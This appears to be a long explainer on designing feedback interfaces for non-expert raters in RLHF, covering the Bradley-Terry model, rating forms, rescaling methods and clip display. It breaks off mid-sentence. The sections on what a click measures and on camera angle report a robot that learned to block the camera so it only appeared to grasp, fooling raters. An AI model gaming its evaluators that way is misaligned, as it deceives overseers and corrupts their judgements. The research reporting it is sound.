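# Designing feedback interfaces for non-expert raters during AI training

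## How live human feedback enters training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. A person watches a simulated robot, or reads two answers from a chatbot, and presses a button. Software turns many such presses into a training signal that changes the system's behaviour. Many raters are non-experts, with no training in machine learning and little or none in the task. The feedback interface is everything they see and use to give feedback, including the clip or text on the screen, the question, the buttons and the instructions. Feedback is live when people give it during a training run and it changes the system within that same run.

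### Policy, reward and reward model

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. The policy is the part of the system that chooses what to do, and the reward is the score that follows each choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses a thermostat as an example. The policy reads the room temperature and switches the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of its target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater at random. Over many attempts, training shifts it towards the choices that earned reward.

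The thermostat's reward fits on one line, but most goals are harder to write down. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula based on the robot's height, speed and rotation. The resulting backflip was clumsier than one trained on about 900 human judgements, which one person gave in less than an hour. RLHF depends on people being able to recognise good behaviour, and almost anyone can tell a good backflip from a bad one.

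The simplest way to train on live human feedback would be to have a person give every reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) rejected this because a policy can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and scoring it all would take far too much human time. They instead trained a reward model, a second network that learns from a modest number of human judgements to predict how people would score new behaviour. The reward model then scores the behaviour that people don't have time to watch.

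A simulated robot's policy produces hours of movement, from which software cuts two clips, or segments, to show a rater. The rater picks, say, the left one, and the pair and the answer go into a database. At its next update, the reward model changes its predictions so that the left clip scores higher relative to the right one, and movements resembling the left clip tend to score higher too. The policy now earns its reward from the revised model, so it shifts towards movements of that kind and supplies different clips for the next question. Because the rater influences the policy only through the reward model, a mistaken click does its damage by distorting the scores of behaviour that no person has looked at.

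### From a click to a number

A click is not a number, so the method needs a rule that connects clicks to rewards. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo rating system in chess. Add up the predicted reward over every step of clip A and call the total *a*; do the same for clip B and call it *b*. Then:

P(rater prefers A) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

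Here exp(*a*) means the constant 2.718 raised to the power *a*. If the predicted rewards total 2 for A and 1 for B, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the rater prefers A. The prediction depends only on the gap between the totals, so 20 and 19 also give 73%. Equal totals give 50%, and a gap of 3 in A's favour gives 95%.

Fitting the reward model reverses this process, inferring rewards from answers. Training adjusts the predictions to make the answers people gave as probable as possible, and the penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. In the worked case, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Because B is the less expected answer, it pushes on the reward gap about 2.7 times as hard as A. A tie counts as half a vote for A and half for B.

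Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by assuming that raters answer at random one time in ten. This lowers a prediction of 73% to 71% and caps all predictions at 95%. Other researchers have proposed different preference models, but Bradley-Terry remains the usual choice.

### What "live" means in three arrangements

In the most immediate form of live feedback, a trainer reacts while watching the agent act, and within moments can see the agent change and respond to that change. The classic system is TAMER, from 2009. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) describes a TAMER agent as learning a model of the trainer's rewards from real-time evaluations and choosing the actions it predicts will earn the most reward, while a separate module accounts for the delay between an action and the trainer's reaction. *Deep TAMER* (2017) extended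 the idea to a bowling video game. Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained a new agent for fifteen minutes. All nine agents ended up scoring at or above their own trainer's average.

No one could watch thousands of hours of play. In the setup that Christiano and colleagues used, raters compare clips while the policy trains and the reward model is refitted, each process running without pausing for the others. The feedback is "live" because the clips show recent behaviour and the answers feed a run still in progress. The policy may have changed by the time an answer arrives, and raters cannot see the effect of any single answer.

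Developers of language models mostly collect judgements in batches between training rounds. Raters compare answers from a fixed version of the model, and the developers then refit the reward model and train the next version. Lambert describes a typical commercial contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the buyer hoping to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Meta collected judgements for Llama 2 in 14 stages. This feedback is only loosely live, because raters judge a version close to the one that will be trained on their judgements, and they see the effect of their work weeks later, if at all. If all the judgements are of the starting model's answers and no more are collected during training, the feedback is not live and is usually called offline.

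The choice of schedule also affects results. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared several schedules on a language model with nine billion parameters. One, offline training, collected every choice using responses from the starting model. Another retrained the model after every 25,600 choices, and others updated it after every 64. The best frequently updated version needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what offline training achieved with 200,000. That version also selected questions based on the reward model's uncertainty, so timing alone does not explain the tenfold reduction. The raters were simulated by a larger model trained on real human feedback. A simulated rater does not get tired, and it answers instantly, as a person would also have to do on a 64-choice cycle.

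### The 2017 experiment

The parallel arrangement goes back to Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. Many later interfaces keep the basic design of theirs, which shows the rater two clips and offers a choice between them, a tie button and a "can't tell" button. The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. All of these have a true score, which the researchers hid from the agent, blacking out the score display in the games, and used afterwards to measure what it had learned.

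Most of the raters were contractors who knew neither the robotics environments nor the algorithm. They received general instructions and a description of one or two sentences for each task, and they played the Atari games for five minutes before rating them. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and an average answer took three to five seconds. Each task needed several hundred to several thousand answers, or 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. The raters judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. On an Atari game, they compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which is 275,000 steps out of a run of 50 million.

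For comparison, the researchers ran the same method with simulated labels, using a program that always chose the clip with the higher true score. On the robotics tasks, 700 labels brought the agents close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. On one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels did clearly better, apparently because the instructions told raters to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which helped it learn to walk.

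The Atari results were more mixed. In most games, agents trained on 5,500 human labels did as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of simulated labels, and often only matched agents trained on 40% fewer simulated labels. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, it beat the standard algorithm trained on the true score, because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking, while the score counts only cars passed. The researchers suggest that human labels generally did worse because raters made mistakes, contractors on the same run labelled inconsistently, and irregular working hours bunched the labels in narrow stretches of the agent's development. On a robotics task, the learning curve was uneven because one contractor didn't keep to the schedule.

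These results are good evidence that non-experts can train an agent this way, but weaker evidence about how much worse they are than a perfect rater. Each learning curve for human feedback comes from a single run, while the curves for simulated feedback average three or five runs. One of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the eight robotics tasks. The researchers also gave all the feedback for the showpiece behaviours that had no score to check against, such as the backflip and a two-legged robot running on one leg, so those behaviours were trained by experts.

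The same paper contains several tests of the design itself, all scored with simulated labels:

- **Live against early-only questions.** When every comparison came from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal and the policy exploited the gap. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical rallies.
- **Clips against single frames.** On the robotics tasks, single frames would have needed far more comparisons to reach the same result. Longer clips taught more per clip and less per frame. Human raters also needed some time just to work out what was going on, however short the clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time had begun to grow in step with clip length.
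- **Comparisons against scores.** Training on comparisons worked much better than training on numerical scores in robotics, where rewards vary widely in size. In the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than plus or minus, neither won consistently.

The last of these comes from a test with a simulated rater that gave exact scores, so it shows only which kind of data is easier for a reward model to fit. The researchers' claim that people compare more consistently than they score is based on their own impression, and they give no figures for it.

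### Language models and their raters

OpenAI researchers applied the method to language models in 2019, and it reached the public with ChatGPT at the end of 2022. The formula stayed the same, but a whole answer, which receives one score, replaces the clip. The two answers respond to the same prompt, whereas two robot clips usually start from different situations. The rater's task changed more than these inputs did, because comparing two paragraphs about tax law may take several minutes and some knowledge of the subject, while a rater can see at a glance which robot has fallen over.

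In 2022 the raters were often crowdworkers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts how Anthropic's researchers let theirs decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not filter them by how far they agreed. By 2025 and 2026 much of the paid work had moved to professionals. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a supplier of training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of over $130 each. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering that rate to civil rights attorneys. A lawyer grading legal answers is an expert in the task, though usually not in machine learning, so findings about novices may not apply.

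Non-experts still give feedback as users of chat products, where they rate an answer with a thumbs up or down or choose the better of two. Lambert notes that some companies train on this feedback, while others use it only for evaluation. AI judges now also supply a good part of the feedback, but the leading developers do not publish how much.

### What a click measures

In the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that a rater clicks one of two items depends only on their predicted rewards. Training therefore treats each response as a measure of what the rater values, even though the interface also affects how the rater responds.

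At OpenAI, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The raters wanted a real grasp but approved this behavior because the picture gave them no sense of depth. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene to make depth visible, without changing what the raters wanted. In the Ant result, a phrase in the instructions also affected the reward model through the raters' judgments, and the robot walked better as a result.

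*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) defines a piece of feedback as a measurement that depends on the state of the person (what they know, how tired they are), the interface (what it displays and which responses it allows) and the agent. The 2017 database kept the two clips and the answer, so a reward model fitted to such records cannot separate a preference for the behaviour from an effect of the display.

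How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Random errors mostly cancel out given more labels, and the one-in-ten allowance covers some of them. A consistent bias, such as towards the longer answer or the clip on the left, does not cancel out, and extra labels only reinforce it in the reward model. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) base their argument in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* on this distinction. They accept that a person who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on, and that many comparisons between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer are sound. They worry about value-laden questions, where people may have no settled view and form one from whatever the page makes prominent. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

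That figure shows how much can depend on unstable answers, but not how many were unstable because of an interface, and a better interface might not have made them all stable. Direct evidence on this is scarce. Lambert calls the design of these interfaces "more of an art than a science" because few people have studied how small changes to the screen alter what raters do.

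## Choosing the form of the rating

Choosing the better of two clips is so common in RLHF that, as Metz and colleagues note, people often use the term to mean learning from pairwise preferences alone. But a rater can also judge a single item by marking it good or bad, giving it a number or putting it in a named class. With two or more items, a rater can pick the better one, say how much better it is, or rank them all. An interface can also ask how an action should change ("more to the left") or why one item is better than another. The form limits how much a model can learn from each answer, and affects how long raters take and how often they make mistakes.

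### What each answer can tell

Information theory measures answers in bits. If an answer has N equally likely values, it carries log₂(N) bits:

| Answer | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad, or A or B | 2 | 1 bit |
| Five-level rating | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Number from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| Ranking of four items | 24 | 4.6 bits |

A ranking of four items contains six pairs but carries less than six bits of information, because some pairs follow from others. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, A must also be above C. Six separate choices could come out in 64 ways, and only 24 of those make a consistent order. Counting the six pairs as separate judgements during training therefore overstates the evidence.

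These figures are upper limits. If a rater marks nine clips in ten as good, each click carries less than half a bit on average, because most clicks are predictable. Errors also reduce the information in each answer. If one A-or-B answer in five is wrong, each carries only about 0.28 bits.

Answers that carry more information can also contain more errors. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 people per task. Some people typed a number for each item, such as the age of a person in a photograph or the distance between two cities. Others saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger value. The researchers then converted the typed numbers into comparisons so that they could measure both methods in the same way, counting errors in five tasks and disagreements in the two that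 had no correct answer. Direct comparisons produced fewer errors or disagreements in all seven tasks, and people finished them faster. For distances between cities, 17% of direct comparisons were wrong, against 46% of those derived from numbers, which is little better than guessing. The median times were 84 seconds for direct comparisons and 305 seconds for typing numbers.

When people judged the areas of circles, the error rate was 6% for direct comparisons and 18% for comparisons derived from the numbers they typed. At those rates, a direct comparison gives about 0.67 bits of information about which circle is larger, roughly twice the 0.32 bits from a derived one. The typed numbers also held some information about how much larger it was.

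Shah and colleagues also worked out when each form gives better estimates of the items' true values. For scores, the average squared error per item is *dσ*²/*n*, where *d* is the number of items, *n* is the number of answers and *σ*² is the variance of the error in a single score. The error for comparisons shrinks with *n* in the same way, but it depends on a different noise level and constant. Comparisons therefore give better estimates only when their noise is low enough. The researchers advise trying both forms on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise before choosing.

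Comparing two items can be faster or slower than scoring one, depending on the items. A rater can compare two circles at a glance, but has to watch both video clips to compare them.

### Good-or-bad ratings and numbers

With binary feedback, the rater clicks good or bad, and the training method receives a plus or a minus. A live method such as TAMER can use this signal directly as a reward. Binary feedback works poorly when nearly all the behaviour gets the same rating, as may happen early in training, because the ratings then give little information about which clips are better.

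Scalar feedback, in which raters give a number, can cause problems if the numbers are treated as exact measurements. One person's 6 may be another's 8, and a rater may not see the step from 3 to 5 as equal to the step from 5 to 7. Researchers have often avoided scalar feedback for this reason.

*From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) compared binary ratings with ratings from 0 to 10, using 90 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker watched 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a green button. Half rated each clip good or bad, and the other half gave it a number from 0 to 10. The researchers did not tell the workers that the second hundred clips repeated the first hundred. Three robotics experts who tried the task beforehand had not noticed the repetition.

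On the second viewing, workers in the binary group gave the same answer 76.3% of the time. Workers in the scalar group repeated their exact number only 25.2% of the time, but came within one point 58.2% of the time and within two points 77.7% of the time. The two-point figure was statistically indistinguishable from the binary group's. The two-point margin is less lenient than it may sound, because two random numbers from 0 to 10 would agree this closely only about 40% of the time, while two random binary clicks would agree half the time. Real raters do not spread their answers evenly, so chance agreement would be higher for both. The result suggests that a designer should read little into the difference between a single 7 and a single 8.

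Scalar ratings also shifted more over the session. In the scalar group, 27 of the 45 workers gave significantly different ratings in the second half, compared with 15 of 45 in the binary group. Raters also differed more from one another when they used scalar ratings. But scalar ratings took almost no extra time, with sessions averaging 29:56 minutes, compared with 29:22 for binary ratings. Yu and colleagues also found no significant difference in how well the two forms tracked the quantities that three common training methods try to estimate.

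### How STEADY rescales a rater's numbers

TAMER performs poorly if no feedback is negative, so scores from 0 to 10 need a dividing line between praise and criticism. Subtracting 5 from every score assumes that 5 is neutral for everyone. Yu and colleagues instead built a filter called STEADY, which finds the line from each rater's own scores:

1. STEADY takes the first 20 scores, puts those above their average in a "good" group and puts the rest in a "bad" group.
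2. It tries each new score in both groups and keeps it wherever it leaves the groups further apart. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the scores in one group would have to move, on average, to match the other.
3. It gives the score a weight. If the score is on the far side of its own group's average, away from the other group, the weight is 1, plus the share of its group that lies between the two averages, plus the share between its group's average and the score. With shares of 0.4 and 0.3, the weight is 1.7. If the score is on the near side, STEADY subtracts the first share instead of adding it, so the weight is usually below 1.
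4. If the score lies within three standard deviations of both groups' averages, STEADY moves the lowest "good" score to the bad group and the highest "bad" score to the good group, unless the new score is itself the extreme one. This reduces the overlap between them.
5. Training receives the weight, with a plus sign for good or a minus sign for bad, in place of the original score.

If a generous rater's first 20 scores average 7.5, a 6 among them goes into the bad group, whereas subtracting 5 would have turned it into mild praise. Anyone reusing the formula in step 3 should check how it weights scores on the near side. There, the weight rises back towards 1 as a score gets closer to the other group, when one would expect it to fall.

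To test the filter, the researchers trained a separate TAMER agent on each worker's feedback and ran each agent ten times on the real robot. Returns could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained on scalar feedback with STEADY averaged 4.22 points more than agents trained on binary feedback, and 5.12 more than agents trained on scalar feedback with 5 subtracted. Unfiltered scalar feedback therefore did about 0.9 points worse than binary feedback, so the advantage came from the rescaling.

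These were real non-experts, but they rated recorded clips and never saw the robot respond to their ratings. The researchers also developed and tested STEADY on the same data, using one easy task. Numerical ratings may be less reliable when people have to give them in real time. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) reports that 50 evaluators gave very different values to near-identical moments.

### A few named classes

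A rater can instead choose from a few labels, such as "bad", "OK" and "good". The training method receives the order of the labels but not the distance between them. Labels let raters express absolute quality, so someone who sees two terrible clips can call both bad, which a choice between A and B does not allow.

The method still has to connect the labels to predicted rewards. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this by counting how many clips receive each label. Suppose a rater calls 30 of 100 clips bad, 50 OK and 20 good. The software sorts the clips by total predicted reward, from lowest to highest, and draws one boundary after the 30th clip and another after the 80th. Training then pushes the predicted rewards of the clips rated OK towards the middle of the band between those boundaries. A stricter rater would produce different boundaries, so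 the method does not require everyone to mean the same thing by "good".

To find a sensible number of classes, one of the researchers rated a simulated running robot using from two to eight classes. Three to seven worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that people struggle to attach a clear meaning to each class when there are too many. This is weak evidence for a design rule, since it comes from one expert and three runs per setting.

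The user study had 20 participants who were unfamiliar with the simulated robots. After watching examples of good and bad behaviour, each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order. The clips lasted one to two seconds. People gave 14.03 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons. On a questionnaire, they reported that rating was less demanding and less discouraging than comparing, and that they felt more successful at it. Yet they liked the two methods equally, and one person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

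The agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. The advantage of ratings was more consistent among the three participants whose agents did best on each task, but selecting the best performers afterwards makes this weaker evidence. More importantly, participants had only two classes to choose from, so the study supports quick good-or-bad ratings of short clips but doesn't directly show how novices handle five labels. The speed difference also needs careful interpretation, because making 8.7 comparisons a minute means watching 17.4 clips a minute, more than the raters of single clips watched.

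A newer study, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), let eight participants choose how many classes to use. They used between 4 and 12, and some put only one clip in a class. Participants each gave 100 ratings per task and reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, although the study did not ask them to try comparisons. The paper's training method draws one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted reward and penalises the gap between that ranking and the rater's. It needs no boundaries, and it trained better agents than White and colleagues' method did from the same human ratings.

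Classes work badly when nearly every clip gets the same label. They also hide differences between clips in the same class, so once an agent's clips are mostly "good", the ratings do little to help it improve. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings, to learn quickly what is broadly good, and then switching to comparisons for finer distinctions.

### Comparisons, strength and rankings

A pairwise comparison records only which of two items the rater prefers. A strict rater and a lenient one can still agree on which item is better, so comparisons avoid much of the inconsistency that arises when raters use a scale differently. They work poorly when the two items are nearly the same. In White and colleagues' study, comparisons for the running robot took more than twice as long as ratings, mainly because the clips looked so alike.

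Asking raters how strongly they prefer an item, with options such as "slightly better" or "much better", can show how far apart the items are. In an example from *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), a person strongly prefers A to C but only weakly prefers A to B, so B is probably better than C, even though nobody compared the two.

Lambert describes one way to use strength, which is to subtract a margin *m* in the reward model's penalty:

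penalty = −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected) − *m*)

Here *r* is the predicted reward and σ converts the gap between two rewards into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the gap is 1, a margin of 3 cuts the probability from 73% to 12% and raises the penalty from 0.31 to 2.13, so training pushes the two rewards much further apart. Meta used a margin for Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. According to Lambert, most developers discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer the rater preferred.

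People may not be able to report small differences reliably. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants recruited on Prolific used a five-point scale to compare chatbot answers to their own past questions. When ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later, they picked the same side in 34 of the 46 pairs they had first rated "much better" (73.9%) and 17 of the 29 they had rated "slightly better" (58.6%). The researchers tested their reward model only on the "much better" pairs. The gap between the two rates could be chance in so small a sample, but it fits with *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which analysed HelpSteer3, a public set of human comparisons. When the other annotators all favoured the same answer, the more strongly they favoured it, the more likely one further annotator was to agree. The analysis did not establish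 that the steps on the scale are equal, so a margin of 3 may not represent three times the preference of a margin of 1.

Kaufmann and colleagues propose inferring the strength of a preference from clues such as response time, because people often answer faster when their preference is strong. Some people are quicker than others, so the method compares times only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one rater. The main experiments on this idea use simulated response times.

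In ranking, the rater puts several items in order, and training uses either the whole order or the pairs within it. Ranking is efficient if the items are short. With four long answers, the rater has to keep them all in mind, and mistakenly putting the best one last reverses three of the six pairs. Software can also build a ranking from pairwise comparisons. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), crowdworkers preferred the ranking built from their own pairwise choices to those built from star ratings or free numerical estimates. Comparing every pair took the longest, since ten items make 45 pairs, although a sorting procedure could skip many of them. Raters can also see many clips at once and compare whole groups. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten expert users tested this against pairwise comparison. Comparing groups produced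 better policies in seven of ten sessions, but the users found pairs easier to use.

### Cues that point to a better action

In all these forms, the rater judges what the agent did. A rater can instead give a relative cue about which way to change the action, without knowing the exact right action. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) used such cues to teach a four-legged robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. For each movement, the rater chose one of three answers: the direction is already right, turn it clockwise, or turn it anticlockwise.

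The cues train a feedback model to predict a small correction for any situation and action. During training, the agent proposes a direction and the feedback model corrects it repeatedly, until the corrections become tiny or reach a set limit. The agent follows the corrected direction in every second practice run and explores by itself in the others. The reward still has to come from the task, such as 10 points for reaching the goal, rather than from a model trained on feedback, as in RLHF. The cues help the agent find that reward sooner.

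With simulated raters, the method needed about a fifth as many labels as good-or-bad feedback in a billiards game, and almost a tenth as many in the navigation task. A label with three options carries at most 1.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for two options, so the number of options alone cannot explain this. A more likely reason is that "clockwise" gives the agent a direction to search next, while "bad" rules out only one direction and those close to it.

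The evidence on real people is much weaker. The researchers supplied the human labels themselves, giving 500 in under 40 minutes, about five seconds each. Those labels were enough to train a robot to cross a real obstacle course with few collisions, but the test does not show whether novices could give the cues correctly. The method also works less well when an agent needs large corrections. When the researchers moved a trained robot to a very different simulated building and allowed it to turn by up to 180 degrees, its success rate fell from 68% to 61% and its collision rate rose from 4% to 21%.

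Cues also need a direction that a person can see and name. "Further left" makes sense for a moving robot, but a rater may not know which way to turn the third joint of an arm.

### Choices with a reason

A comparison does not show why the rater chose one item over the other. Someone may prefer a green mushroom to a brown one for its colour, smell or size. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask raters to choose an item, say which item is better on each feature, and describe in words which features mattered.

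The method assumes that any feature the rater leaves out did not matter. Suppose a rater prefers mushroom A to B and mentions only colour and shape. The software can swap a feature the rater left out, such as weight, between the two mushrooms, keep the answer the same and add the new pair to the training data. If the mushrooms differ on four such features, swapping them in every possible combination creates 15 extra pairs from a single answer.

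Peng and colleagues compared three forms of feedback using 36 Prolific participants, 12 for each form. One group only chose between mushrooms, another also compared their features, and the third did both and described what mattered. Each participant answered 30 questions. Reward models trained on the third group's answers were the most accurate, and the benefit was greatest when only a few features affected the reward.

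The third group did not take significantly longer or report significantly more difficulty or frustration than the group that only made choices. The second group was slower and reported more difficulty and frustration, even though it had less to do than the third. With 12 people in each group, this odd pattern may be due to chance, so the study is weak evidence that asking raters for reasons adds no time, difficulty or frustration.

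The study has a larger limitation as evidence about preferences, because the researchers gave participants a formula for how tasty each mushroom was and taught them to apply it. Participants could therefore look up which features mattered. People judging by their own taste may not know their reasons, or may leave out one that seems too obvious to mention, and the software would then create false training pairs. The swaps also need features that software can change separately. Peng and colleagues note that this is hard with text; for example, there is no simple way to swap the toxicity of two answers.

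### Comments, sketches and edits from professionals

Experts can also show how to fix the item. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 21 professional designers at Apple, who reviewed web pages made by a language model. The designers spent 10.5 minutes on each of four tasks: choosing the better of two pages, writing comments, marking problem areas on the page with a note, and editing the page in design software. A language model then rewrote the pages to follow the comments and annotations. Each improved page and its original became a training pair, with the improved page as the preferred version.

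Six researchers later looked at pairs from all four tasks, without knowing which page was supposed to win, and picked the better one:

| Feedback | Items collected | Researchers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two pages | 1,063 | 49.2% |
| Comments | 152 | 57.3% |
| Sketches with notes | 181 | 63.6% |
| Edits | 64 | 76.1% |

The best page-making model was trained on sketches, and the second best was trained on edits. Training on choices or comments made no difference or made the model slightly worse, even though the designers had made almost six times as many choices as sketches.

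The agreement figures do not show that designers judge better when they edit, because the two methods produced different kinds of pairs. Designers making choices compared two different pages, after software had removed the obviously bad ones, while an edit paired a page with a deliberately improved version of it. Edited pairs are easier to agree on, which may be why they are useful for training. The researchers themselves judged the final models, and a wider group of users might have ranked them differently.

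Lay raters would probably not do as well as the designers, who had between 2 and over 30 years of experience and estimated that they spent a third of their working time on revisions. To edit, a rater must be able to produce a good result, not just recognise one as in a comparison. Even the designers' comments were sometimes too general for the language model to act on, such as a request to improve a page's "information hierarchy", and a novice's comment that "it looks messy" would be even harder to act on. Marking the part that looks wrong takes less skill, so it may be the most promising of the three for lay raters, but this study did not test it on them.

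### Matching the form to the work

A system can also combine forms. *MAVRL* (2026) trains one reward model on demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals, so a designer doesn't have to use the same question throughout. None of these studies tested every form with the same non-experts on the same task, so some of the matches below are judgement calls.

| Form | Task | Rater | Training method |
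|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Short actions that clearly help or hurt | Novices with a little practice | TAMER-style live training, or a reward model |
| Number from 0 to 10 | Behaviour that varies by degree | People who will each give well over 20 ratings | One that rescales each person's scores, such as STEADY |
| Three to seven named classes | Short clips where absolute quality matters | Novices who have seen examples of good and bad | A reward model that uses the order of the classes |
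| Pairwise comparison | Items that are quick to take in and visibly different | Novices, including groups with different standards | A Bradley-Terry reward model |
| Comparison with strength | Pairs with both large and small differences | Careful raters; treat a novice's "slightly better" with caution | Bradley-Terry with a margin, or with the weak choices removed |
| Ranking | About four short items | People with time to study them all | One that treats the ranking as a single answer |
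| Relative cue | Movement with a visible direction | People who can see which way is better; untested on novices | A correction model alongside a task reward |
| Choice with a reason | Items with a few separate, nameable features | People who know what drove their choice | A reward model built from those features |
| Comment, sketch or edit | Work that takes skill to improve | Professionals | A reward model trained on before-and-after pairs |

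## Showing the behaviour to be compared

People can judge only what they notice on the screen. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) had 21 people compare videos of a robot arm moving cans from one table to another. Each person judged 105 pairs on a plain screen with two clips side by side. The researchers then asked each person which of 11 features of the robot's movement they had noticed. Everyone had noticed the collisions, but 18 people had missed power use, 14 the force of contact, 8 the angle between the gripper and the can, and 7 the speed.

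A video does not show power use or contact force, so the group could not have noticed them. Speed and angle were visible, but about a third of the group still missed them. A reward model trained on these people's answers would learn little about whether they prefer a fast robot or a slow one.

### Clip length, starting points and replay

The very short clips used in the 2017 experiment suit a running robot, because one stride looks much like the next. A task with a beginning and an end needs longer clips. Two seconds of an arm holding a can do not show whether the arm later drops it. Lyu and colleagues therefore showed the whole movement, in clips of up to about eight seconds. People using the plain screen took about 12 seconds per pair.

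Longer clips make credit assignment harder. An eight-second clip at 20 frames a second has 160 frames, and the reward model cannot infer from a single click which of them led to the rater's answer. Lyu and colleagues did not vary clip length, so their study does not show which length works best. A reasonable starting point is the shortest clip that contains the event a rater would care about and its result.

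When two clips start from different situations, raters may mistake an easier start for better behaviour. If one robot starts a metre from its goal and the other starts five metres away, the first may look better even if it moves badly. Two chatbot answers share a prompt. In a simulator, software can give two robot clips the same start by returning to a saved moment and running two versions of the behaviour from there. Mismatched clips are still useful, because a pair with one robot standing and the other lying on the floor teaches the reward model that standing is better. They are less useful for teaching it which of two standing robots walks better.

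Replay helps raters catch details that pass quickly. Before building their tool, Lyu and colleagues watched 12 people compare 36 pairs of clips each, then reviewed the screen recordings with them. One person had missed a small collision between a can and the table. Several wanted to jump to particular moments, which is slow in an ordinary video player. The finished tool has one button that plays both clips together, which makes timing easy to compare, and separate controls for studying each clip alone.

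Camera angle matters too, as OpenAI found when its robot only appeared to grasp an object. All 12 people preferred to watch the can task from the front. But the front view makes it hard to judge how close a can comes to the edge of the table, so the tool switches to an overhead picture to show this distance.

### Choosing pairs that people can tell apart

A pair of behaviours can be too similar to judge quickly, as with White and colleagues' running robots, or too obvious to be worth judging. If raters only compare standing with lying down, the robot may learn to stand still. Raters also need to compare behaviours such as crawling and lying still, so that the robot learns that moving forward has value.

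Many systems choose pairs by training several reward models and looking for clips on which their predictions disagree. This finds questions that the software cannot answer, but a person may not be able to answer them either. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, generate pairs designed to bring out a difference in what people might want. Their method assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the length of a delivery robot's route and the distance it travels on asphalt. The software has to discover the weights:

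1. It keeps a large set of guesses about the weights, all equally likely at the start.
2. It samples some of these guesses and keeps the ones that differ most from each other.
3. For each remaining guess, it plans the route that would be best if that guess were right. A guess that asphalt is very bad produces a detour, while a guess that only distance matters produces a straight line.
4. It calculates how much it would expect to learn from the rater's choice between each pair of routes, and keeps the best pair.
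5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 in altered scenes, for example with a different surface on one of the roads, and shows the rater the best pair it has found in any scene.
6. After the rater answers, it makes the guesses that fit the answer more likely and starts again.

The calculation in step 4 is:

expected gain = H(*w*) − average of H(*w* | answer)

Here *w* stands for the weights and H for the software's uncertainty about them, so the gain is the uncertainty before the answer minus the average uncertainty after it. Suppose only two equally likely guesses about the weights remain. If one gives a 95% chance that the rater picks A and the other a 95% chance of B, the answer provides about 0.71 bits of information. If the chances are only 60% for A and 60% for B, it provides about 0.03 bits. The best pairs are therefore those where the software can't predict which option the rater will prefer,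 but the rater will probably be sure.

Tung and colleagues tested this on 25 people recruited on a university campus. In one task, a robot arm carried coffee across a table and had to avoid passing over electronics. In the other, a delivery robot had to avoid asphalt roads. Participants made six choices per task with CRED and six with each of two alternatives. One alternative planned routes from the software's average guess, with some random variation. The other chose among random movements in random scenes. All three drew the two routes as arrows on a picture of the scene, so raters could see each whole route at once without playing a video. The median results were:

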